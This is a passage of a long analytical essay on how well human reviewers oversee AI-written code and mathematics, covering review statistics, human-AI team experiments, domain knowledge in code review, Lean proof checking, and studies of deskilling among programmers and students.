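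The number of bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than the number of pull requests overall. He and colleagues cannot tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix in the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change. That is mildly reassuring, but the check was coarse and some faults take months to surface. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because it reflects the decisions of the same overloaded reviewers whose judgement is in question.

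This was a single company that was keen on AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it. Other records also show review declining, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents data from 224 organisations, in which human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other pull requests. AI-written ones were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the results by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

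*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than human ones, which suggests that reviewers were engaging with them. Those pull requests also merged faster on average. Some of the comments may have been instructions to the agent rather than criticism of its code, so it is hard to say how much scrutiny they represent.

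Osmani quotes much worse figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams went from low to high use of AI. Pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Teams with mature engineering practices did no better than the rest. Osmani points out that Faros sells products in this market, so its numbers need independent confirmation. But Faros counted incidents, which a revert rate can miss, so both results could be true.

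### Reviewers' own account

Engineers describe approving code they only partly understand. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people think human reviewers are overwhelmed.

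Among respondents, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood such code as thoroughly as code written by people. Asked how well reviewers understand what they approve, 58% said that they grasp the intent but not every detail, and another 11% said that they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

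Missing some details isn't always a failure, and nobody knows how thoroughly the same people understood their colleagues' code before agents arrived. It is more worrying that 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. A reviewer with too little time can still do useful work by concentrating on a change to payment code and skimming a change to a button label, but only if she can tell which one matters more.

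The survey suggests that most organisations couldn't apply the escaped-defect formula to themselves. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks escaped defects, while 30% said it tracks how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) its AI tools use.

### The case against adding a reviewer

If reviewers miss so much, a team might do better without them. The broadest evidence for this view comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, as approving a change does. When the AI was better than the people, adding a person made the result worse.

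Medical trials have produced similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. *AI Consilium* cites two later trials in which AI helped physicians, but physicians with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

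The dermatology experiment shows the same pattern. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that their model was right in 87.5% of the decisions, while the physicians who had seen its answers were right in 82.6%. Physicians kept a correct answer 31 times when the model was wrong. But 61 times they started and ended with a wrong answer, although the model had shown them the right one. Rejecting good advice led to more errors than accepting bad advice did, so telling reviewers simply to challenge everything would be a mistake.

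These results carry over to code review only in part. In the experiments a person could replace the AI's right answer with a wrong one, whereas a code reviewer mostly accepts a change or sends it back. If she wrongly rejects a good change, the team loses an afternoon, but no defect reaches a customer. Even a reviewer who catches only 20% of the defects lets fewer through than no reviewer would. The experiments also generally count every error the same, but for the shop a day's delay does much less harm than charging hundreds of people twice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that a person and an AI together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two. This supports assigning people to review the changes where they know something the agent doesn't, and not assigning them to some of the others.

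This reply assumes that having a reviewer doesn't change how everyone else behaves. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms, casts doubt on that assumption. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight anyway creates a false sense of security, makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, and lets the agencies and companies behind them shift responsibility to the staff who operate them. In a software team, the equivalent would be a manager who cuts the testing budget because an engineer approves every change, and the cut would let in more defects than the engineer catches.

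Green was writing about decisions such as whether to detain someone before trial, which can't be tested and undone the way code can. He wants an institution to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, before it relies on either, so his criticism doesn't support letting algorithms run unsupervised. A software company could meet a modest version of this demand by measuring what its reviewers catch. If they catch almost nothing in some kinds of change, it would be more honest to release those changes on automated checks alone, and to say so, than to keep collecting reviewers' approvals. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes already go out without human review.

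Somebody would still have to answer for those changes. In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents said the person who requested a change is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Only 14% named the person who approved it.

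## What domain knowledge adds to a review

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to add partial refunds, so that a customer who ordered three items can cancel one before the parcel leaves. The agent writes the feature and its tests pass. The code could still be wrong in several ways, and an engineer who would notice one fault might miss the others, because each takes a different kind of knowledge to see.

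### Four kinds of knowledge

Recall of syntax and tools includes knowing how to write a loop in a given language or which command runs the tests. If the agent passes a function the price and quantity in the wrong order, a reviewer who remembers that function will notice. She can do without this knowledge more easily than the other kinds, because compilers and tests catch many such faults and she can look up most of the rest. It still matters when a line looks right but means something else, like the one that Rust dropped from the released version of Bun.

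A working model of the system means knowing how its parts affect one another and why people built them that way. Suppose the agent writes code that marks an order as "refunded" after a partial refund. The warehouse runs a separate program that cancels the shipment of any order with that status, so the customer's other two items never ship. The diff looks fine, and the tests pass because they don't include the warehouse's program. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, warns that generated code does not automatically respect hidden design decisions and implicit constraints. De La Cruz analyses talks, essays and papers about AI in software, so the work doesn't show how often such faults occur.

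Engineers also learn how particular types of systems fail. Payment confirmations get lost, which is how the shop came to charge a customer twice. Two clerks might also press the refund button at the same moment. The program checks for each clerk that the item hasn't been refunded yet, both checks succeed, and the shop refunds it twice. Even an engineer who joined from another company last week could find this fault. A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that it looked like the work of a talented junior engineer and only someone with experience would see the problem.

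Finally, knowing the field that the software serves helps a reviewer find faults. The shop has to report its sales for tax. If the refund code returns the customer's money but leaves the reported sale unchanged, the shop pays tax on an item it never sold. The program runs without crashing and does what the agent and the engineer intended, but an accountant could find the fault without reading any code.

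Few engineers have all this knowledge for every change they approve, but a team can divide it among several people. The person who signs off then needs enough knowledge to recognise whom to ask. An engineer who doesn't realise that refunds affect tax won't think to show the change to an accountant.

### Expertise and finding faults

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft. They interviewed and observed developers, surveyed hundreds more, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Developers and managers named finding defects as the main reason for review, yet only about one comment in eight concerned a defect, usually a small, local one. The main difficulty was understanding the change, including why its author had made it. Most surveyed developers said they took longer to review unfamiliar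 files and that reviewers who already knew the code gave better feedback.

Records of reviews support those opinions. Amiangshu Bosu, Michaela Greiler and Christian Bird (2015) built a program to classify review comments as useful or not, partly by whether the code's author made changes in response, and applied it to 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. People who had reviewed a file before made useful comments about twice as often as those seeing it for the first time. This is good evidence that a working model of the system helps reviewers, although a useful comment may concern a confusing name rather than a serious fault, and reviewers were not assigned to files at random.

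General programming experience seems to predict the quality of a review less well than domain knowledge does. Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. The application was new to all of them, so the experiment couldn't test whether familiarity with the code helps. But the results suggest that someone can program for years without learning much about how web applications get attacked.

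A reviewer also doesn't always use what she knows, as the shop's payments expert showed when she approved the retry loop. Larissa Braz and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review code that was vulnerable because it lacked a check on users' input. Many who missed the vulnerability the first time found it once the researchers had warned them that it was there. Those people had the necessary knowledge but lacked a reason to apply it. In a later experiment, the same group found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them far more likely to find a vulnerability, and that adding a checklist helped little more.

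All this research is about code that people wrote. It probably understates how hard an agent's change is to understand, because a reviewer puzzled by a colleague's code can ask him why he wrote it that way and get an answer from memory.

### When a machine can check the answer

A reviewer needs less knowledge of how the work was done when something else can check the result. Anthropic's engineers were happiest to delegate tasks that took little effort to check compared with doing them. Mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel checks the steps using basic logical axioms, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear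 in the others.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof took up about 17 million lines of Lean code. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof. No one could read the whole proof, but the checker can verify that each step follows. A person still has to read the statement that the code proves and the definitions it relies on.

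Nobody has proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model writes this claim in Lean but defines "prime" so loosely that every positive whole number counts as one. The claim is now easy to prove, since every even number is 1 plus the number before it. Lean correctly accepts the model's proof, because it only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. Anyone who remembers what a prime is can see that the definition is wrong, but in research mathematics it can take years of study to understand the definitions.

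OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how much work this leaves for people. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

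OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had released the day before. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

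A subtler problem was that some manuscripts came with Lean code that did not state the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), in a post on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a count by the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, which found this problem in around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. The blog calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself and adds that OpenAI never claimed the code proved more. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily believe the conjecture was settled, unless she knew enough algebra to compare the two statements.

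Even when the formal statement is right, the check may not apply to the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a piece of school algebra. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof which used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0 that expression equals −1, whereas p(0) is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model produced a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who relied on Lean's verdict would have believed that the false proof was sound.

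Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the paper bounds the size of a solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The Lean code uses a different calculation that needs m + 5, so its result is weaker. They say the Lean code cannot confirm that the paper is right, but they do not say the paper is wrong.

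How much this matters depends on what somebody wants from the proof. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The code is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided its final statement is faithful, but not for someone who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate in other work. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, but that claim is about all possible texts, and an expert can still compare one paper with its code.

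Mathematicians have usually expected authors to do such checks themselves. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group of mathematicians, describes the norm that authors understand their argument, verify it and take full responsibility for it. Someone can now prompt a model for an argument and publish it without being able to do any of this, which leaves the work to readers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, and just one had a formal check. A formal check in Lean doesn't show whether a manuscript is relevant. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, and that subject experts guide the shared libraries of formal mathematics.

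Software tests give much weaker guarantees than a Lean proof, but they change the reviewer's job in a similar way. If the shop had a thorough set of tests for refunds, she could spend less time on how the code works and more on whether the tests describe the refunds the shop wants. She would need to remember less syntax but know just as much about tax.

### When only an expert can judge

Some work has no such checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers on AI, and researchers who had written those papers graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000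 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring two and one on a conference scale from one to six.

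David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The five character traits at the centre of the study looked hand-picked to him. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few that didn't. Neither complaint is about broken code, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to get a better conclusion. A reviewer who checked only that the code ran and that the paper reported its output honestly would have found little wrong.

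The authors were also impressed by the agents' surveys of the literature, and they recognised the agents' first ideas as similar to their own early approaches. But the agents gave up on those ideas after small tests, and both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Knowing what else a researcher could have tried helps a reviewer see this as a mistake. Africa and Nguyen knew because they and their colleagues had spent months on the same questions.

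The study doesn't measure how much that knowledge helped, because nobody with less of it graded the papers for comparison. Some faults, such as both papers running over the page limit, took no expertise to spot. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach to the question, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Two papers is also a very small sample. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, though newer models may do better. The study is therefore better evidence of what expert reviewers look for in open-ended work than of how far agents will get with it.

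### Why engineers stopped reading machine code

Programmers used to inspect the machine code that compilers produced, and now hardly any do. One could argue that engineers will stop reading agents' code for the same reason, and that most of the knowledge they need to review it will matter only to specialists.

Compilers earned this trust without being perfect. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong machine code for some valid program. They detected this by compiling the same program with several compilers and comparing what the compiled versions output. The language's rules determined what each test program should output, so if two compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong.

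This method would not work nearly as well for agents. Suppose an engineer at a shop asks two agents to add partial refunds, and only one of them includes a share of the delivery charge. Both have done what she asked, because her request left that question open. A compiler has no such decisions to make, because the source code has already settled them. An agent has to make many, and only someone who knows the shop can judge whether it chose well.

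Compilers can surprise people too. C leaves the effect of certain operations undefined, and a compiler may assume that a program never performs them. In 2009, part of the Linux operating system was found to use a memory address before checking that the address was valid. Because using an invalid address is undefined in C, the compiler treated the check as unnecessary and removed it, which created a security hole. Engineers had to know what C leaves undefined to explain the fault.

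Teams keep the source code they compile and can recreate the machine code from it, but they usually discard the conversation that led an agent to write its code. The agent's code is then the only complete record of what the program does. An engineer who can't read that code can rely only on the agent's account when a customer asks why a refund was too small.

The analogy does hold for some agent work. When Claude translated Bun, the old program determined what the new one should do, much as source code determines what a compiler should produce, and Sumner could reasonably leave much of the result unread. Agents are also getting better at asking about gaps in a request. An agent that asked whether to refund the delivery charge would remove that risk, but the engineer would still have to know the answer or whom to ask. De La Cruz makes a similar point by citing Fred Brooks, who argued in 1987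 that no single technology would remove the essential difficulty of building software. Better tools reduce the work of writing code, but somebody still has to work out what people need from it.

### When AI reviewers know more than the engineer

An AI reviewer has read about more databases, languages and types of attack than any engineer could. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the software engineer Danjou describes having several AI reviewers look for faults in each of his changes from different angles, and admits that they find database problems he would have let through. If they find faults better than he does, his own knowledge may seem redundant.

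There is some evidence that language models can help review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. When the code contained mistakes that a language model had made naturally, evaluators preferred the trained model's criticism to a person's in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it reported some bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

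Models have improved greatly since then, so today's AI reviewers probably catch more. But the experiment mostly used short pieces of code from chat conversations. Reviewing them required knowledge of the language and common mistakes, but not of a larger system. The contractors also hadn't built the code and didn't have to maintain it. The result is therefore strong evidence that an AI can match people on the first and third kinds of knowledge, but it provides little evidence about the other two.

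Combining several AI reviewers helps less if they all miss the same faults. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of the faults would together miss only 9% if their errors were independent, but they would still miss 30% if they overlooked the same ones. Danjou says his reviewers share blind spots because they share an underlying model, though he hasn't measured this. In the OpenAI experiment, one version of GPT-4 found many errors in code by closely related models, so the overlap isn't complete.

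Using a model from another company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Those tests were not code reviews, so the size of the overlap in code review is uncertain. Still, a team shouldn't multiply the miss rates of its AI reviewers as if their errors were independent.

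AI reviewers can also find a fault without recognising its importance. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that was told to review them as a conference would. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it noticed many of the same faults as Africa and Nguyen, including the hand-picked traits. But it listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its opinion. Because both papers deserved rejection, it is unclear whether the stricter reviewer could recognise good work or would have rejected any paper.

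AI reviewers most clearly lack information that nobody has written down. Danjou's examples are a customer who left because an earlier, cleverer version of a feature had caused trouble, and a remark in a corridor that became a constraint on the design. The shop's engineers might all know that the warehouse cancels "refunded" orders, even if nobody has recorded it. An AI reviewer with access to the shop's code but not the warehouse's could not discover this, however much it knew about refunds in general. An engineer at Anthropic similarly said that he knew things about his team's codebase that Claude would not know by default.

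A company can reduce this gap by writing more down. Danjou recommends connecting the model to support tickets, design documents and records of past incidents, and says that a model that seemed poor at a codebase often improves once it has them. This limits the case for human knowledge, because a reviewer no longer has to remember a rule that someone has recorded. But people tend to write down what they expect others to need, and the shop's staff may not think of the warehouse until an order fails to arrive. A written rule can also go out of date, and then somebody has to know the system well enough to notice.

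The engineer also has to decide what to do with the AI reviewers' findings. Suppose one finding is that two clerks could refund the same item at once, and another is that the database already prevents this. If she knows how the database handles simultaneous requests, she can tell which is right in a few minutes, or write a test to find out. If she doesn't, she may accept whichever finding is worded more confidently, even though she is still accountable for the approval.

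## How reviewers lose skill or never acquire it

Two engineers at the online shop could approve the same faulty retry loop, and their approvals would look the same, although one has lost the skill to catch the fault and the other never acquired it. The first spent a night five years ago tracing a double charge back to a lost confirmation, but she has left such problems to agents for the past two years and no longer thinks of that possibility. The second joined last year and has given every payment bug to an agent, so he has never seen a confirmation go missing.

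The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls losing a skill "deskilling" and failing to acquire one "never-skilling". To show deskilling, researchers have to compare people with their own earlier performance, whereas to show never-skilling they compare learners who used an AI tool with learners who didn't. Deskilling affects experienced engineers and the teams that rely on their judgement today. Never-skilling affects newcomers first, and their employer some years later, when it needs senior reviewers and has none. It may also be harder to notice, because someone who never had the skill has no better past performance to compare with.

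Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that a professional learning an unfamiliar library is still forming skill in that area, however skilled they are elsewhere. An engineer with twenty years' experience who has just started to review payment code is therefore at risk of both losing skill in familiar work and never acquiring it in the new area.

### Learning a library with an AI assistant

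The most direct evidence about programmers concerns how they acquire skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. After a short warm-up, the programmers had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

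The researchers randomly gave half the participants a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Both groups had written instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had also told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. That gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score without AI, though both the paper and the company's summary call it a 17% difference. The raw figures in the paper give a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The estimate is also imprecise because each group had only 26 people. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the true gap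 between about 4 and 27 percentage points.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it. Some people in the AI group lost much of their time advantage to writing questions, which took at least one of them 11 minutes in total. An agent that needs less prompting would probably save more time. Shen and Tamkin expect it would also reduce learning further, but they did not test one.

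Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", yet 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. At every level of experience, participants who worked without AI scored higher on average than those who used it. The groups were too small for firm conclusions about each level, but there is no sign in these results that long experience protects people when the subject is new to them.

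The quiz left out code writing, because a programmer can easily look up syntax, and covered three abilities that matter for oversight: finding and diagnosing errors, reading code, and understanding the library's concepts. The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the reading questions. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. They reasonably attribute the pattern to the number of errors people ran into during the tasks, which was typically three without AI and one with it. Some of these errors were typing slips that taught little, but others arose from the library itself. For instance, Trio raises an error if a programmer passes it a call to a function instead of the function, and someone who has to fix this without help learns how the library starts its tasks.

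The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
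| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people in the last row spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least. That suggests programmers learn from errors only if they work out the fix themselves. Those who asked only about concepts also hit many errors but resolved them alone. Some participants typed out the assistant's code by hand, which brought no noticeable benefit over pasting it.

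This table is weak evidence that the way people use the assistant affects how much they learn. The participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may have been more able or more interested to begin with, and one of the groups has only two people. The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. If they were stronger programmers than the other twelve, even they might have learned more without the assistant.

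In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus rejects the main comparison. She argues that the people without AI had to work in an unfamiliar browser editor that seemed to lack code completion, while the others had the assistant to complete code for them. On her account, the experiment compared people who had tools with people who had none, and put both groups under needless stress. She also objects that the quiz came straight after the tasks, whereas a teacher would normally test people again later.

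The objection about tools casts more doubt on the time result than on the quiz result, because the group with the worse tools scored higher on the quiz. The lack of code completion may still have widened the gap in scores, if it forced that group to practise more than programmers without AI normally would. The objection about timing is harder to answer, because nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later. Anthropic acknowledges that the quiz may not predict longer-term skill.

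### Students who learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite in an experiment with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They could use AI in half of the laboratory sessions, chosen at random. The students then took a short test without AI.

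Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The gain equals 0.27 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely students' scores vary. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. The researchers found more rule-breaking on the first test among students with access to AI, but calculated that it explains at most a modest part of the gain.

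The students may have learned more because of which work they delegated. With AI, they spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. The test covered facts and concepts rather than writing, so they had more time for the work it measured. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the assistant could instead take over the struggle with errors, through which people learned much of what the quiz covered.

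If this is right, AI could help reviewers with some kinds of knowledge and hinder them with others. Like the students, an engineer at the shop who asks a model to explain how refunds affect sales tax may well learn the rules faster than she would from a manual. An engineer who asks it to find out why a refund failed gets the answer without practising how to find it.

### Fractions and logic puzzles

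In two other experiments, researchers removed the AI after a period of practice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. The assistant group also skipped more, 20% compared with 11%, although skipping brought no reward.

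The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the first trial. They excluded people who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions.

The second trial fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, so its estimate is better. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third trial found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and most participants would have learned fractions at school, so the results are better evidence about missed practice and willingness to persist than about lasting loss of skill. Persistence still matters in review, because a reviewer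 who expects an immediate answer may stop looking before she finds the fault.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to a set of logical rules. During a 20-minute middle phase, some could pay a small part of their earnings to learn where one object belonged. Everyone then solved puzzles alone.

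Participants without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. The differences were weak by the usual statistical standards. In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but those who had had cheap help took longer.

After accounting for ability and effort, Wu and colleagues found that how often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. People who worked alone for a larger share of each puzzle before asking improved more. Because of the help, people's performance during the middle phase overstated how well they would do by themselves. A manager who judges engineers by the work they produce with agents could likewise overestimate what they can do alone.

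### Seven years of programming practice

Laboratory sessions are short, so records of practice over years are a useful addition. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming exercises and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it when users solved more problems at the first attempt and made fewer rapid retries while debugging.

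After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice fitted this pattern more strongly improved more slowly. A fit one standard deviation stronger was associated with about 18 fewer points of rating gain, roughly 6% of the average gain. This held only for users whom Yao did not find on the entry lists of two elite competitions that ban AI and check for its use. Among users on those lists, the link was smaller and could have been due to chance. Among users who had started in the AI era and reached the university competition, teams whose members had moved further towards the pattern did slightly better.

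Yao suggests that some people let AI do their practice while others use it to practise better, and that results in a contest without AI show the difference. The data fit this account but can't establish it. The shift in how people practised did not coincide closely with the release of any AI tool, and other factors, such as the problems people chose, may explain part of the pattern. The link to slower improvement is also small. But the study covers far more time than the experiments do, and it suggests that two programmers with equally tidy records can differ a good deal in what they can do alone.

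### Asking for explanations or for answers

In all of these studies, people who kept doing the thinking themselves tended to learn more than people who left it to AI. One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that AI harms learning when people ask it for answers and helps when they ask for explanations.

Whether people asked AI for explanations doesn't fully account for the different results. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 21 of the 25 people whose recordings they analysed asked for at least one explanation, and only 16 asked for code, yet the group with AI still learned less on average. Contractor and Reyes found that 57% of the students with access used AI to explain concepts, and the group with access learned more. Since many people in both groups sought explanations, something else must differ between the experiments. A good candidate is how closely the work people delegated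 matched what the test measured.

It is also unclear whether asking for explanations causes better learning. In their second trial, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant. On the final problems, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had an assistant. But the 37 people who had the assistant and said they did not use it solved 89%, even though they had much the same practice as the group without AI. The most likely reason is that people who turn down easy help are better at fractions or more determined, although the simple problems at the start had not shown a difference. If so, the same selection could explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

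A stronger test is to vary what the AI offers. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared three groups among nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. One group had a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another had a tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, and the third had no AI. According to Fan's summary, the ordinary tutor raised students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. The tutor that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as the group without AI.

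The experiment assigned tutors to students at random, so the students' own character cannot explain the difference. The result supports the idea that withholding answers protects learning, but the students with hints did no better than those without AI. Fan also warns that such an experiment assigns a tool but doesn't control how students think when they use it, because a student can use hints passively or study a full answer carefully. In Fan's review, three studies randomized the AI's design and none randomized how people used it.

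In one of those three studies, a semester-long trial, students who got only prompts to reflect on their work revised it less often than students who were told what to change. This result is a reason for caution about the advice to make learners do more for themselves. A junior engineer who has no idea why a refund failed may likewise gain little from an agent that answers every question with another question.

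The same tool can also affect beginners in opposite ways. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. Three months in a real job is much closer to an engineer's situation than an hour with a quiz. AI improved the lawyers' drafting while they had it. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than colleagues who never had, but junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average. More of these juniors' scores were either good or poor, which the researchers interpret as AI speeding up some juniors' learning and replacing it for others. An average hides this split, so a company that wants to know whether its juniors are learning has to test them individually.

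### Doctors and pilots who already had the skill

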